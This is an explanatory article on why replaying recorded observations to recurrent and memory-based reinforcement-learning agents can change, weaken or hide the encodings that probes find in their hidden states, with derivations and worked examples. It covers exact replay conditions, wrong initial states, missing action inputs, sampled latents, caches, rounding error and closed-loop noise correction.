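# Why fixed replayed stimuli can weaken or hide encodings in recurrent and memory-based agents

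## What changes when an agent is shown a recording instead of acting?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation that depends partly on that action. A single observation rarely contains everything the agent needs, so many agents keep a memory of the episode so far. To learn what such an agent represents internally (its position, its goal, its next few moves), researchers record the activity of its neural network. They can do this while the agent acts or while they feed the network a sequence of observations prepared beforehand.

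Showing an agent a prepared sequence gives the experimenter far more control than letting it act. This carries little risk if the network has no memory, because the same picture always produces the same activations. In a network with memory, the activations also depend partly on the agent's own earlier actions, and a recording may give it a different history or none. A goal or position estimate that is easy to decode while the agent acts may then look weak or absent. It is unclear how often this happens. Few experiments on artificial agents have directly compared activations during action with activations during replay, so much of the argument rests on how the networks work and on related evidence.

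### An agent in a corridor

*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a small T-shaped maze that dates from 2002. The agent starts at one end of a hallway and has to reach a goal that lies either north or south of the junction at the other end. Its observation is three digits. In the first cell they are 1,1,0 if the goal is to the north and 0,1,1 if it is to the south. In every later hallway cell they are 1,0,1, and at the junction they are 0,1,0. The agent can step in any of the four compass directions. Each step gives a small negative reward, the correct turn at the junction gives 4, and the wrong one gives -1.

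At the junction, the current observation doesn't show which way to turn, so the agent must have retained information from the first one. A recurrent agent keeps this information in its hidden state, a list of numbers that the network carries from each time step to the next. The policy maps the hidden state to an action or to a probability for each action. Some agents have no hidden state and instead reread a window of past inputs at every step. The term "memory-based agent" covers both kinds.

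A researcher can test whether the hidden state contains a variable, such as which side the goal is on or how many cells the agent has walked, by training a probe. This is a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict the variable's true value from hidden states collected over many episodes. If the probe predicts well on episodes it was not trained on, the hidden state has an encoding of the variable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a typical study of this kind. It trained linear probes on the recurrent memory of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the probes could predict which squares the agent would later step onto and which way it would push each box. It also trained baseline probes on the observation alone, to check that the agent, rather than the probe, had worked out the answer.

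An encoding here is information that somebody can read out, whether or not the agent uses it. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) repeats the usual warning that probe accuracy does not by itself identify a causal mechanism.

### How past actions get into the hidden state

Write o(t) for the observation at time t, a(t) for the action and h(t) for the hidden state. A general form of the update is

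h(t) = f( h(t−1), o(t), a(t−1) )

where f is the trained network. The policy then picks a(t) from h(t), the environment responds with o(t+1), and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop: actions determine later observations. In an open loop somebody has fixed the observations in advance and the agent's choices alter nothing.

Past actions affect h(t) in two ways. One is through the observations they caused. If the agent in the corridor walks straight ahead, the network receives the goal cue and then one hallway reading per cell. If the agent takes extra steps along the way, the network receives the same cue followed by more of the same hallway readings. The weights are the same in both cases, but the input sequences differ, so the hidden state at the junction generally differs too.

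The other route is the term a(t−1), the previous action, which is supplied as a separate input. If the agent bumps into the side wall on its third step, it gets the same hallway reading as if it had advanced. A network with the action input can still leave that step out of its count of cells walked, while one without it can at best infer the action from the hidden state that produced it. That inference becomes unreliable once somebody else chooses the moves.

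Schlegel and colleagues write the simplest version of the action input as an added term,

h(t) = σ( Wˣ x(t) + Wᵃ a(t−1) + b )

where x(t) joins the current observation to the previous hidden state, Wˣ, Wᵃ and b are learned weights, and σ is a squashing function. Anyone who plays back observations to such a network has to put something into the Wᵃ term: the recorded action, zeros, or whatever the agent would choose now. Those are three different experiments.

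How much the action input matters depends on the task. In the plain hallway, Schlegel and colleagues found similar median success for all their designs, and the most consistent was a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a common recurrent design) with no action input. They attribute this to the first cue meaning the same thing whatever route the agent takes afterwards. They then changed the maze so that the agent must turn and move forward, and sees the goal cue only when it faces the right wall. Networks without the action input could not learn this version, and networks that only added the action to the other inputs did not learn it within 300,000 steps. The most successful designs multiply the action with the other inputs, which in effect gives each action its own set of weights. These experiments tested learning to solve a maze, not replay, but they indicate that a recording without actions is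 likely to cause problems in tasks where the observation makes sense only together with the movement that led to it.

Many agents have no action input. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's update using only the observation and the previous hidden state. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) does the same, but its agent has no vision and senses only its own motion, so the observation itself contains the information about movement. Rewards can also be inputs, as *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) points out, and they too depend on what the agent did.

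### Four ways to record the same network

It helps to sort recordings by where the inputs come from and what state the memory is in when they arrive.

| Condition | What the network receives | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live run | Observations that result from the agent's own actions | The whole loop of memory, action and consequence | Control over the input, which differs from run to run |
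| Exact replay | Every input of one of the agent's own live runs, from the same initial hidden state | The agent's own history | Any effect of its present choices on what comes next |
| Foreign trajectory | Observations that another agent, a person or a script produced | A coherent history from a real episode | The match between that history and the agent's own policy |
| Isolated stimulus | An observation without the history that would normally precede it | The response to the present input | Everything that memory would have contributed |

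*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that forage for food and water on a 96-by-96 grid while avoiding predators. At every step of the live runs, the researchers logged the 512 numbers of the hidden state along with the position, the action and about thirty other variables. They then fitted a linear decoder to predict where the agent had been or would be, and it beat chance up to 50–100 steps into the past and the future. The agent's own policy determined those future positions, so if a script had been steering, the decoder would have had different positions to predict.

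Exact replay can reproduce an agent's original activations, but only under conditions on the inputs and the network's settings that take some care to meet. One of these conditions concerns the initial hidden state, as an experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They recorded one repeating cycle of observations from a trained agent's own behaviour and fed it repeatedly to copies of the network that started from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of the copies settled into stable cycles, but most of those cycles produced actions other than the recorded ones. Replaying the agent's own observations is therefore not enough if the network starts from the wrong hidden state. Li and colleagues did not probe the mismatched cycles, which they call "ghost orbits", for any feature, so it is unknown what happens to a position or goal encoding in them.

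("Replay" in reinforcement learning more often means experience replay, the reuse of stored episodes for training. Here the weights stay frozen and the only question is what the network's activations contain. Training has an open-loop problem of its own: according to *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025), identical recurrent networks learn along different paths in open and closed loop even when they end at the same solution.)

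A foreign trajectory is the most common kind of shared test material, because researchers can reuse one set of episodes for any number of agents. The history it contains is valid, but the agent being tested would not necessarily have produced it. In the corridor, a recording of a hesitant walker shows a brisk agent a long stretch of hallway that it might never choose to see.

Showing the agent a stimulus in isolation removes the most context. Wijmans and colleagues tested something close to this in their blind navigator by rebuilding its memory at each step from only the last k observations, starting from zeros. With its full history, the agent reached its goal about 95% of the time in unfamiliar houses. With k equal to 1, it almost never did. Performance kept improving until k was about a thousand steps, during which the agent covers 89 metres on average. This measures navigation, and a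 probe might still find something in the truncated memory, but a network that can no longer navigate is a poor place to look for an encoding of location. *PIRLNav* (2023) describes a related problem in training, where a network that starts from zeros in mid-episode has a hidden state that does not match the one it had when the data were collected.

### Why anyone would want a fixed stimulus

Live runs make agents harder to compare. Two agents that act for themselves see different things, so a difference in their activations may come from the networks or only from what each agent saw. For example, an early checkpoint of the corridor agent wanders near the start, while a late one walks straight to the junction. If a probe does better on the late checkpoint, the change in route may be the reason. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) raises a related worry that, when agents are trained from different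 random seeds, how far their representations agree can depend on the policies they learned.

Some methods require common inputs. One is representational similarity analysis, which *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) borrows from neuroscience. It records the activations that each state in a list evokes, then computes how similar the activations are for every pair of states. Two networks with quite different designs can then be compared through their tables of similarities, but only if both tables refer to the same states.

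Using recordings also reduces the number of agents that have to be run. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) placed 100 language models on a common map by measuring the probability each model assigned to the actions in 500 recorded episodes. Two of the models had generated the episodes, and the other 98 never had to run in the environment. The researchers also compared eight models directly, by running each one and having the others score its episodes. The 100-model map ranked the distances between the 28 pairs of those eight models in much the same order as the direct measurement did (a rank correlation of 0.88). When the eight models' own pooled episodes served as the common recording, the correlation rose to 0.95, but the distances then overstated the size of the differences by a median factor of 7.5.

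That result is reasonable support for using fixed recordings, but it concerns action probabilities, not activations. Fujikawa and colleagues also acknowledge that recorded histories "need not coincide with those that an agent reaches through its own actions". In their bounds, the error from this mismatch grows with the maximum length of an episode. *Active Neural Matter* (2026) makes a stronger objection for systems whose actions change their next observation, arguing that fixing the sequence would suppress the adaptation being tested.

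One compromise is to fix the starting conditions and let the agent act from there. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) placed agents at the same 50 starting positions and headings at each of 36 training checkpoints, then let them act. This is fairer than comparing arbitrary live runs, and each agent's history still comes from its own actions, but the observations diverge after the first few steps.

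### What a weak reading could mean

A probe may decode a feature well in live runs but poorly when the network receives a recording. One possible reason is that the recording has changed the information the network holds. The network may not compute the feature at all. For example, if the corridor network counts its steps from the action input and the recording supplies zeros there, it can't count them. Or the network may compute the feature more weakly. Its memory of the goal cue might fade if the recorded walker stays in the hallway longer than the agent ever did in training.

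A recording can also change the format of an encoding without removing any information. It pushes the hidden state into a region where the information lies along other directions, so a probe trained on live activations misses it, while a freshly trained one would find it. From the first probe's score alone, this looks the same as a loss. A low score may also have nothing to do with the recording. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained their foraging agents without an extra objective that rewarded them for predicting their own position, the decoder could no longer beat chance, even in live runs. Anyone who had tested such an agent only in replay might have blamed the replay. Telling these cases apart takes further tests, beginning with a live run of the same agent.

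The remaining possibility is that the network encodes the agent's choice but the probe is scored against the wrong labels. If a recording shows the walker turning north at a junction where the agent would have turned south, a probe that correctly decodes the agent's next turn as "south" is marked wrong. A probe can also score well by decoding goals that are not the agent's own. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) fed recorded goal-directed behaviour through a frozen sequence model, and linear probes recovered the subgoals behind the behaviour although the data did not spell them out. Those subgoals belonged to whoever produced the recording.

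## When does replaying a recording reproduce the agent's activations exactly?

A replay is exact when the network has the same weights, starts in the same state, and receives the same inputs and random numbers as in the live run. The replay is exact even if nothing carries out the actions the network chooses. This follows from the form of the update.

### Why matching the inputs is enough

Collect everything the network receives at step t into one list, x(t): the observation, plus the previous action and reward if the network takes them. Let ε(t) stand for any random numbers that the network uses at that step. With frozen weights,

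h(t) = f( h(t−1), x(t), ε(t) )

Let h be the hidden state in the live run and h′ the hidden state in the replay. Suppose h′(0) = h(0), and x and ε are the same in both runs at every step. If the hidden states agree at step t−1, then f receives the same three arguments in both runs, so h′(t) = h(t). Since they agree at step 0, by induction they agree at every step of the episode. The activations inside the network also agree, because the network computes them from the same three arguments.

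Whether a replay is exact doesn't depend on the actions the agent chooses during it, because a complete recording already contains everything the original actions contributed to later inputs. Being unable to act therefore doesn't weaken an encoding by itself. A probe applied to an exact replay receives the same activations as in the live run and produces the same output.

An agent that samples its actions may draw a different action during replay, even when it computes the same probabilities as before. This is harmless as long as the replay code feeds back the recorded action as the next input. If the code feeds back the newly drawn action instead, the inputs change from the first disagreement onwards. For example, if an agent picks one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 at every step, two independent draws agree 82% of the time, so the first disagreement comes,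 on average, at about the sixth step.

### What to save

Each premise of the proof corresponds to something that a researcher has to save during the live run.

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Observations as the network received them, after cropping, scaling and stacking | The replay code processes raw observations differently |
| Previous actions and rewards, where the network takes them as inputs | The network receives zeros, or the right values at the wrong step |
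| Reset flags, which mark where episodes begin | Memory leaks from one episode into the next, or disappears in the middle of one |
| Normalisation statistics | The same raw reading becomes a different input |
| The memory at the first replayed step | The network starts with a different past |
| Random draws inside the network | Sampled parts of the memory take other values |
| Weights, network mode, number format and batch size | The network computes a slightly or entirely different function |

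Changes in normalisation are easy to overlook, but they can give the network a different input for the same logged observation. Many training programs subtract a running average from each observation and divide by a running standard deviation, and both keep changing during training. A distance reading of 12 becomes 1.0 when the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. If the average later becomes 11 and the standard deviation 4, the same reading becomes 0.25.

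Reset flags matter most when a program processes many episodes together. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) store whole episodes for their recurrent maze agents and pad the shorter ones with zeros to equal length. A separate mask records which steps really happened. Without it, a researcher might collect hidden states that the network produced while reading padding. Some agents never reset. Schlegel and colleagues point out that the hidden state accumulates the agent's entire history, and that novel observations could damage it irreparably if nothing resets it periodically. Such an agent's only true starting point is its first step, so a researcher who wants to replay a later segment needs the hidden state saved at the start of that segment.

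Researchers can test a replay by logging the hidden states during the live run and comparing them with the replayed ones. The proof implies that some input, random draw or setting differed at the first step where the two sets of states differ. A difference at step 1 suggests that the initial state or the normalisation is the cause, while one that first appears when the agent turns suggests the action input.

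### Starting in the middle of an episode

Researchers often need only part of an episode, such as the fifty steps before a junction. The easiest method is to start there with the hidden state set to zero, but zero is generally the wrong value at any step after the first. It is right at the start of an episode for agents like those of Tinker and colleagues, which begin with zeros for both the hidden state and the previous action.

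Training programs face the same difficulty when they feed stored fragments of episodes to a recurrent network. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) describes the usual precaution, which is to store some preceding history with each fragment, together with the hidden state at the start of that history. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied how these stored states become stale during training as the network's weights change. The stored state stays exact when a researcher analyses an agent with frozen weights.

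How long a wrong start matters depends on how fast the network forgets. Take a memory that consists of a single number:

h(t) = λ h(t−1) + u(t)

Here u(t) is the contribution of the current inputs, and λ is the fraction of the old value that survives each step. Run two copies on the same inputs from different starting values, and let e(t) be the difference between them. Subtracting one equation from the other removes u(t), which leaves

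e(t) = λ e(t−1), and therefore e(t) = λᵗ e(0)

With λ = 0.9, 12% of the initial error remains after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. With λ = 0.99, 61% remains after 50 steps, and the error takes 458 steps to fall to 1%. With λ = 1, the error never fades. The memory is then a perfect integrator, which adds up its inputs, such as a count of cells walked. If a replay starts 30 cells down the corridor with the count at zero, the count stays 30 too low until the end. The changes in the count are still right, so a score based on correlation within the episode would look perfect even though a score based on absolute error would be very poor.

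Real hidden states contain hundreds of numbers, and f is not linear. The formula still holds as an upper limit if each step of the network multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most λ. Trained networks need not satisfy this for any λ below 1. Differences along some directions in the hidden state may fade within a few steps while others persist. Gated networks such as the GRU also adjust how fast they forget at each step according to their inputs. A network can even have several stable patterns of activity, in which case a wrong start may put it into the wrong pattern permanently. Li and colleagues found this when many of their randomly started copies settled into "ghost orbits".

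Suppose the corridor agent sees the goal cue at step 1 and the replay begins from a zero state at step 10. Part of the initial error is then the missing cue. This part fades only because the live agent also loses the cue, until neither copy's state contains it. The replay never recovers the information. Errors from a wrong start therefore last longest in the information the agent retains longest. An agent that solves a long corridor, for example, has to retain the cue with a factor close to 1, so that part of the error barely fades.

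That conclusion comes from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it directly with probes. It does fit the behaviour of Wijmans and colleagues' blind navigator, whose performance kept improving until its rebuilt memory covered about a thousand steps. If 99% of an initial error fades in a thousand steps, λ is about 0.995. For comparison, *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) trains an agent for Atari games with a context of 160 steps, partly to make its hidden states more accurate. Over 160 steps, an initial error would shrink to 1% if λ is about 0.97, but a fifth of it would remain if λ is 0.99.

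### A missing or shifted action input

A wrong start introduces one error, whereas a missing input introduces a new one at every step. If the omission changes the memory by d each time, then

e(t) = λ e(t−1) + d

With λ = 0.9, the error levels off at d/(1−λ), or ten times d, the size of a single omission. With λ = 1, it grows by d at every step without limit. In the additive network of Schlegel and colleagues, the missing term is Wᵃ a(t−1), so d depends on which action the agent took.

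Supplying the actions one step too early is a less obvious fault. The network should receive a(t−1) with o(t), but logs often store a(t) and o(t) in the same row. An agent that walks straight ahead repeats the same action, so the shifted input is almost always identical to the correct one, and the replay looks fine until the agent turns. The error stays small in a perfect integrator, because the sum is never off by more than about one step's movement. It would be more serious in a network that uses the preceding movement to interpret each observation, because the network would use the wrong movement at every turn.

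### Random numbers inside the network

Some agents draw random numbers as part of their memory update. The best-known are the Dreamer agents, which learn a model of their environment and use it to train on imagined episodes. Their memory has a deterministic part h and a sampled part z, called a latent variable. In simplified form,

h(t) = f( h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1) )

z(t) is a random draw from q( z | h(t), o(t) )

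The distribution q is the posterior, the model's estimate of the latent variable after the observation arrives. A second distribution, the prior, predicts z(t) from h(t) alone. Tinker and colleagues use a prior and a posterior in a similar way, in a model whose hidden state feeds into the networks that choose and evaluate actions.

A common way to draw such a value is z = μ + σε, where the network computes the mean μ and the spread σ, and ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Two replays with identical observations and actions but different ε get different values of z(1), and therefore different values of h(2) and later states. With σ = 0.5, two independent draws of the same latent variable typically differ by about 0.7. Later observations bring the two replays closer together to the extent that the posterior depends on those observations, but nothing makes the paths coincide.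 The replay is therefore inexact, but that alone doesn't establish how much the noise lowers a probe's score.

A researcher can make the replay exact by saving either ε or z during the original run and reusing it. Setting ε to zero, so that z always equals its mean, makes the replay repeatable but produces a sequence of activations that the agent never had in the original run.

Saving only the random seed may not be enough to reproduce the activations exactly. A random number generator produces its numbers in a fixed order, and in a live run the environment and the choice of action may use some of them. A replay skips those draws, so the latent variables receive different numbers than they did in the live run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related problem in language models, where a different order of computation can change the random sequence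 even under a fixed seed.

Dropout is another source of randomness. It switches off a random subset of a network's units on each pass during training, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that saves the mask, or pattern of disabled units, when the agent acts and applies it again when the training program revisits that step. Any change in the policy's output then comes from a change in the weights. The masks are binary and often take less space than the states or actions. The same method would work when replaying a recording for analysis. Researchers usually switch dropout off for evaluation, and then there is no mask to save. But if the live activations come from training episodes with dropout on, a replay with dropout off won't reproduce them exactly.

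### A shortened context window

An attention-based network keeps its memory as keys and values, two vectors that each layer computes for every input. Later steps use the keys to determine how much of each value to take in. Programs usually store these vectors in a cache to avoid recomputing them.

*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) gives the attention version of the induction argument. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values don't depend on later ones. The keys and values computed once for a prefix therefore match those from a fresh pass over the longer sequence, apart from rounding. The prefix must begin at the start of the sequence. If the beginning is cut off, or part of a language-model agent's transcript is missing, the argument fails for later positions because the context before them has changed.

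*Callo* (2026) measured how cached keys and values become inaccurate when the text before them changes. It used 240 recorded requests from a coding agent, SWE-agent, in which part of the earlier context had been edited, and compared the old entries with freshly computed ones at 240,461 positions. The entries agreed up to rounding in the lowest layer but differed in deeper layers, because those layers had attended to the edited text. The differences were small enough for the system to use the old entries to draft its next words. *Callo* did not test probes, but the pattern is relevant to probing because the edit left only the lowest layer's keys and values intact, and these contain no information about earlier text.

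Stacked layers also extend the memory beyond the nominal window. Suppose each layer can attend to the present position and the K−1 positions before it, and the agent keeps its cached entries as the window moves. The first layer reaches back K−1 steps. The second layer can reach back 2(K−1) steps because it attends to first-layer results from up to K−1 steps earlier, and a network with L layers can reach back L(K−1). With a window of 64 steps and 4 layers, that is 252 steps, so a replay of only the last 64 observations would miss part of what shaped the activations. Those 64 observations are sufficient if the agent instead discards the cache and recomputes everything from them at each step.

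### Rounding and batch size

Even if every item on the list is satisfied, a replay may not match the original activations to the last digit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Yuan and colleagues give an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1.0 gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 to 1.0 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

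On a graphics processor (GPU), the order of addition usually depends on the shape of the computation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gave results identical to the last bit, but processing a row alone instead of in a batch with others changed that row's result. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that language-model servers group requests into batches according to demand, so the order of addition for the same request can vary between runs. Replaying an agent often changes the batch size too, because the live agent handles one observation at a time and the analysis program might process a hundred stored episodes at once.

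Rounding differences can have large effects when a network's output determines its next input. Thinking Machines asked a language model for 1,000 answers to one prompt, with random sampling turned off, and received 80 different texts. All of them shared the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York City". When the model ran with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics test across these combinations was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit numbers.

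A replay blocks this route, because a changed output can't alter the recorded inputs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) comes closest to measuring the differences that remain. Khatri trained 768 probes on the activations of three language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews or recognise spam, then compared the probes' verdicts between runs that differed in batch size, number format or both. Changing only the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations by about 1%. At the end of the prompt, where both runs had processed the same text, 0.076% of verdicts changed. After 20 generated tokens, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced different text, but only 0.15% where the text had stayed the same. In 32-bit numbers with only the batch size changed, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

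Rounding is a serious obstacle to repeating a live run but a minor one when replaying its recorded inputs. It is unlikely to explain why a probe works well in live runs but fails in replay. Khatri also found that overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Comparing a replay with the live run step by step is therefore a better check than comparing their average scores.

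Studies disagree about whether cached and recomputed attention give the same numbers. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) report that three models generated different text with and without a cache in every 16-bit (float16) comparison, but the same text in 32-bit. Thinking Machines describes a possible cause, which is that handling cached and new entries separately can change how a program groups its additions. If it adds in blocks of 32, then 80 cached entries and 48 new ones need five blocks when handled separately but four when handled together. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that rebuilt keys and values matched the originals to the last bit in several models, even one with weights compressed to 4 bits. These results may be compatible, because identical stored entries can still give different sums when a program adds them in a different order.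 The 100% divergence rate comes from one study, however, and Khatri found that changing the batch size in float16 led to divergence in only 3.6% of cases by the 20th token.

All of these measurements come from language models. A recurrent agent might accumulate more rounding error, because it carries its rounded state forward for thousands of steps. The formula for a missing input gives a rough limit if d stands for the rounding error at each step. Khatri's 32-bit runs differed by about 7 parts in 10 million while generating text. If a perfect integrator picked up that much error at every step, always in the same direction, it would be off by 0.7% after 10,000 steps. Real rounding errors partly cancel, so the actual error should be smaller. Many small reinforcement-learning agents already run in 32-bit numbers, but the same calculation gives a much larger error for a 16-bit format.

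Bit-for-bit replay is possible even between different programs. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, one program generates text and another rereads it to compute the probabilities used in training. Thinking Machines made the two programs agree exactly, and the measured divergence between their probabilities stayed at zero throughout the run. In a run that corrected for the mismatch instead of removing it, the divergence stayed around 0.001. In a separate speed test, the company's batch-independent routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

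### How the requirements differ between kinds of memory

The simplest form of memory is frame-stacking, in which a network with no hidden state receives the last k observations together. An observation stops affecting this network after k steps, whereas its effect on a recurrent network may never disappear completely.

| | Frame-stacking | Recurrent | Attention-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must match at the start | The previous k−1 observations | The whole hidden state | All earlier inputs within reach, or the cached entries |
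| How long a wrong start lasts | k−1 steps, then the error is exactly zero | Shrinks as λᵗ if the network forgets, otherwise indefinitely | Until the missing inputs are out of reach, or indefinitely if the network attends to its full history |
| Previous actions and rewards | Needed if they are part of the stack | Needed at every step if they are inputs | Needed at every position if they are inputs |
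| What a reset does | Refills the stack, with blanks or copies of the first frame | Restores the initial hidden state | Empties the cache and restarts the position count |
| Sampled values or dropout | Affect only the current step | Can affect every later step | Can affect later steps through cached entries |
| Rounding errors | Do not carry over | Carry over in the hidden state | Carry over in cached entries |

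If an agent receives a stack of four frames, a researcher can start anywhere in an episode, supply the three preceding frames, and get the original activations. For an attention-based agent with a limited window, the researcher can calculate how much history is enough. The design of a recurrent network does not determine this, because the rate of forgetting depends on the trained weights and the inputs. Researchers have to measure the amount needed, for example by starting copies of the network from different hidden states, feeding them the same recording, and counting the steps until their activations agree. Many agents combine several kinds of memory, such as a recurrent network that receives stacked frames, and an exact replay has to meet the requirements of each.

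## Why can the same observations leave the agent in a different internal state?

If two copies of a network receive the same inputs but end up with different activations, they must have started in different states or drawn different random numbers. This follows from the induction argument. The size and duration of the difference also depend on the loop between the agent and its environment. In a live run, a disturbance in the agent's memory changes what the agent does and therefore what it sees next, which often undoes the disturbance. In a replay, the observations stay the same regardless of the agent's memory, so the disturbance can't be corrected this way.

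### Feedback that corrects internal noise

Buckley and Toyoizumi (2018), in *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity*, work this out for a brain reduced to a single number, B, which stands for its overall activity. When the animal isn't moving, the loop is open:

dB/dt = −B/τ + I + ξ

Here I is input from the outside world, ξ is random noise of strength σ² that arises inside the brain, and τ is the time constant, the time that B takes to decay to 37% of its starting value. Leave out I for the moment and let V be the variance of B, the average squared size of its fluctuations. The leak removes variance at a rate of 2V/τ and the noise adds σ² per unit of time. These balance when

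V(open) = σ²τ/2

When the animal moves, its activity changes its own sensory input. The model adds this as a feedback term, wB:

dB/dt = −B/τ + wB + I + ξ

If w is negative, the feedback is corrective. An animal that drifts to the right sees the scene shift and steers left. The first two terms combine into −B(1−wτ)/τ, so this is the old equation with a shorter time constant, τ/(1−wτ), and

V(live) = V(open) / (1−wτ)

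For the replay, Buckley and Toyoizumi record the feedback and play it to an identical brain with fresh noise:

dB(replay)/dt = −B(replay)/τ + wB(live) + ξ(new)

The input is the same as before, but it now depends on the original brain's activity. Because the equation is linear, B(replay) is the sum of a part that responds only to the new noise and a part, R, that responds only to the recording. The first part has variance V(open), as if there were no feedback.

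To find the variance of R, first take the average of the product R × B(live), and call it C. In the steady state C no longer changes. R leaks at the rate 1/τ and B(live) at the rate (1−wτ)/τ, while the recording contributes wV(live), so

C = wτ V(live) / (2−wτ)

The variance of R loses 2V(R)/τ and gains 2wC per unit of time, which gives V(R) = wτC. Adding the two parts gives

V(replay) = V(open) + (wτ)² V(live) / (2−wτ)

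In Buckley and Toyoizumi's example, τ is 1.05 and w is −0.5, so wτ is −0.525. The live variance is 1/1.525, or 0.66, times the open-loop variance, and the replay variance is 1.07 times the open-loop variance. Only about 7% of the replay variance (0.07 of 1.07) comes from the recording, and the rest comes from the second brain's own noise, which nothing corrects.

The corrections in the recording are for errors that the second brain didn't make. Wherever the original activity was too high, the recording contains a downward push, which the second brain receives whatever its own activity is at the time. C is therefore negative, and the correlation between the live and the replayed fluctuations is about −0.16.

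Let e be the difference between the replayed and the live activity. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

de/dt = −e/τ + ξ(new) − ξ(live)

The feedback no longer appears in the equation for e. If both runs have the same starting value and the same noise, or no noise, e stays at zero and the replay reproduces the live activity exactly. If the noise is independent between runs, the variance of e is twice V(open), which in the example is three times the variance of the live activity.

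How replay affects a probe depends on what the probe decodes. Suppose that an outside signal, such as which side the goal is on, stays constant through an episode, and that the recording contains both the signal and the feedback. The average response to the signal is then τI/(1−wτ) in both live runs and replay, but the noise variance is 1.6 times as high in replay. If a linear probe explained half the variance in live runs, a new probe trained on the replayed activity would explain 38%. Buckley and Toyoizumi don't make this calculation, but it follows from their equations.

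The size of the effect varies with the memory and the feedback:

| Time constant and feedback | Live variance (open loop = 1) | Replay variance (open loop = 1) | Replay divided by live |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1.05, w = −0.5 (the published example) | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.6 |
| τ = 10.5, w = −0.5 | 0.16 | 1.61 | 10 |
| τ = 1.05, w = +0.5 | 2.11 | 1.39 | 0.66 |

With a memory ten times as long, the probe in the example would drop from 50% to 9%, because a longer memory accumulates more noise and so loses more without live correction. Positive feedback reverses the effect because the live loop then amplifies the noise, making a constant signal easier to read in the replay.

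The model has a single variable, and its feedback is linear and immediate, so these numbers don't carry over to any particular network. In recordings from zebrafish larvae, Buckley and Toyoizumi found that brain activity fluctuated less under live control than in replay, as the model predicts. They conclude that replaying sensory input can't fully recreate the activity of an active brain. That is reasonable for a brain because nobody can save and reuse its noise, but a researcher can do so in an artificial network.

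Independent noise can leave two copies of a controller in different states even when both receive the same sensor input. In *The situated HKB model*, Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013) simulated a two-wheeled robot that climbs towards the peak of a stimulus, such as the brightest point in a room. The state of its nonlinear controller is one number, the phase difference between two oscillators. They fed the robot's sensor input to a second, passive copy of the controller. Without noise, the copy converged to the original even from a different starting state. They then added independent noise to both controllers. The difference between the two noise signals had a variance of 0.0002, while the difference between the two controllers' states had a variance of 0.00123, about six times as much.

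The factor of six shows that the controller's memory accumulates the mismatch, as the equation for e predicts. Aguilera and colleagues infer that a passive copy will fluctuate more than the real agent, but the factor of six doesn't establish that, because it compares the mismatch with the noise they added, not with the live robot's fluctuations.

### A history unlike anything in training

Even without internal noise, a network can also end up in an unusual state if its history contains something that wasn't in its training. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how long the effect of one strange observation lasts in *POPGym Arcade*, a set of simple video games. Each game has one version that shows the agent everything it needs and another that hides part of it. The agents learn to estimate the future reward from each possible action, called its Q value, and choose the action with the highest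 Q value.

The test used CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a recurrent design called the linear recurrent unit. Agents of this design had average returns of at least 0.95 out of a possible 1 on every version of the game. Wang and colleagues recorded the observations from a trained agent's clean run, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to one of them, and passed the sequence through the network again. The other observations stayed the same, so any later change had to come through memory.

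Fifty steps after the noisy observation, the agent still chose a different action than in the clean run. After a hundred steps, its choice matched the clean run again, but the noise had made the Q values negative. Wang and colleagues call this "poisoning" of the recurrent state.

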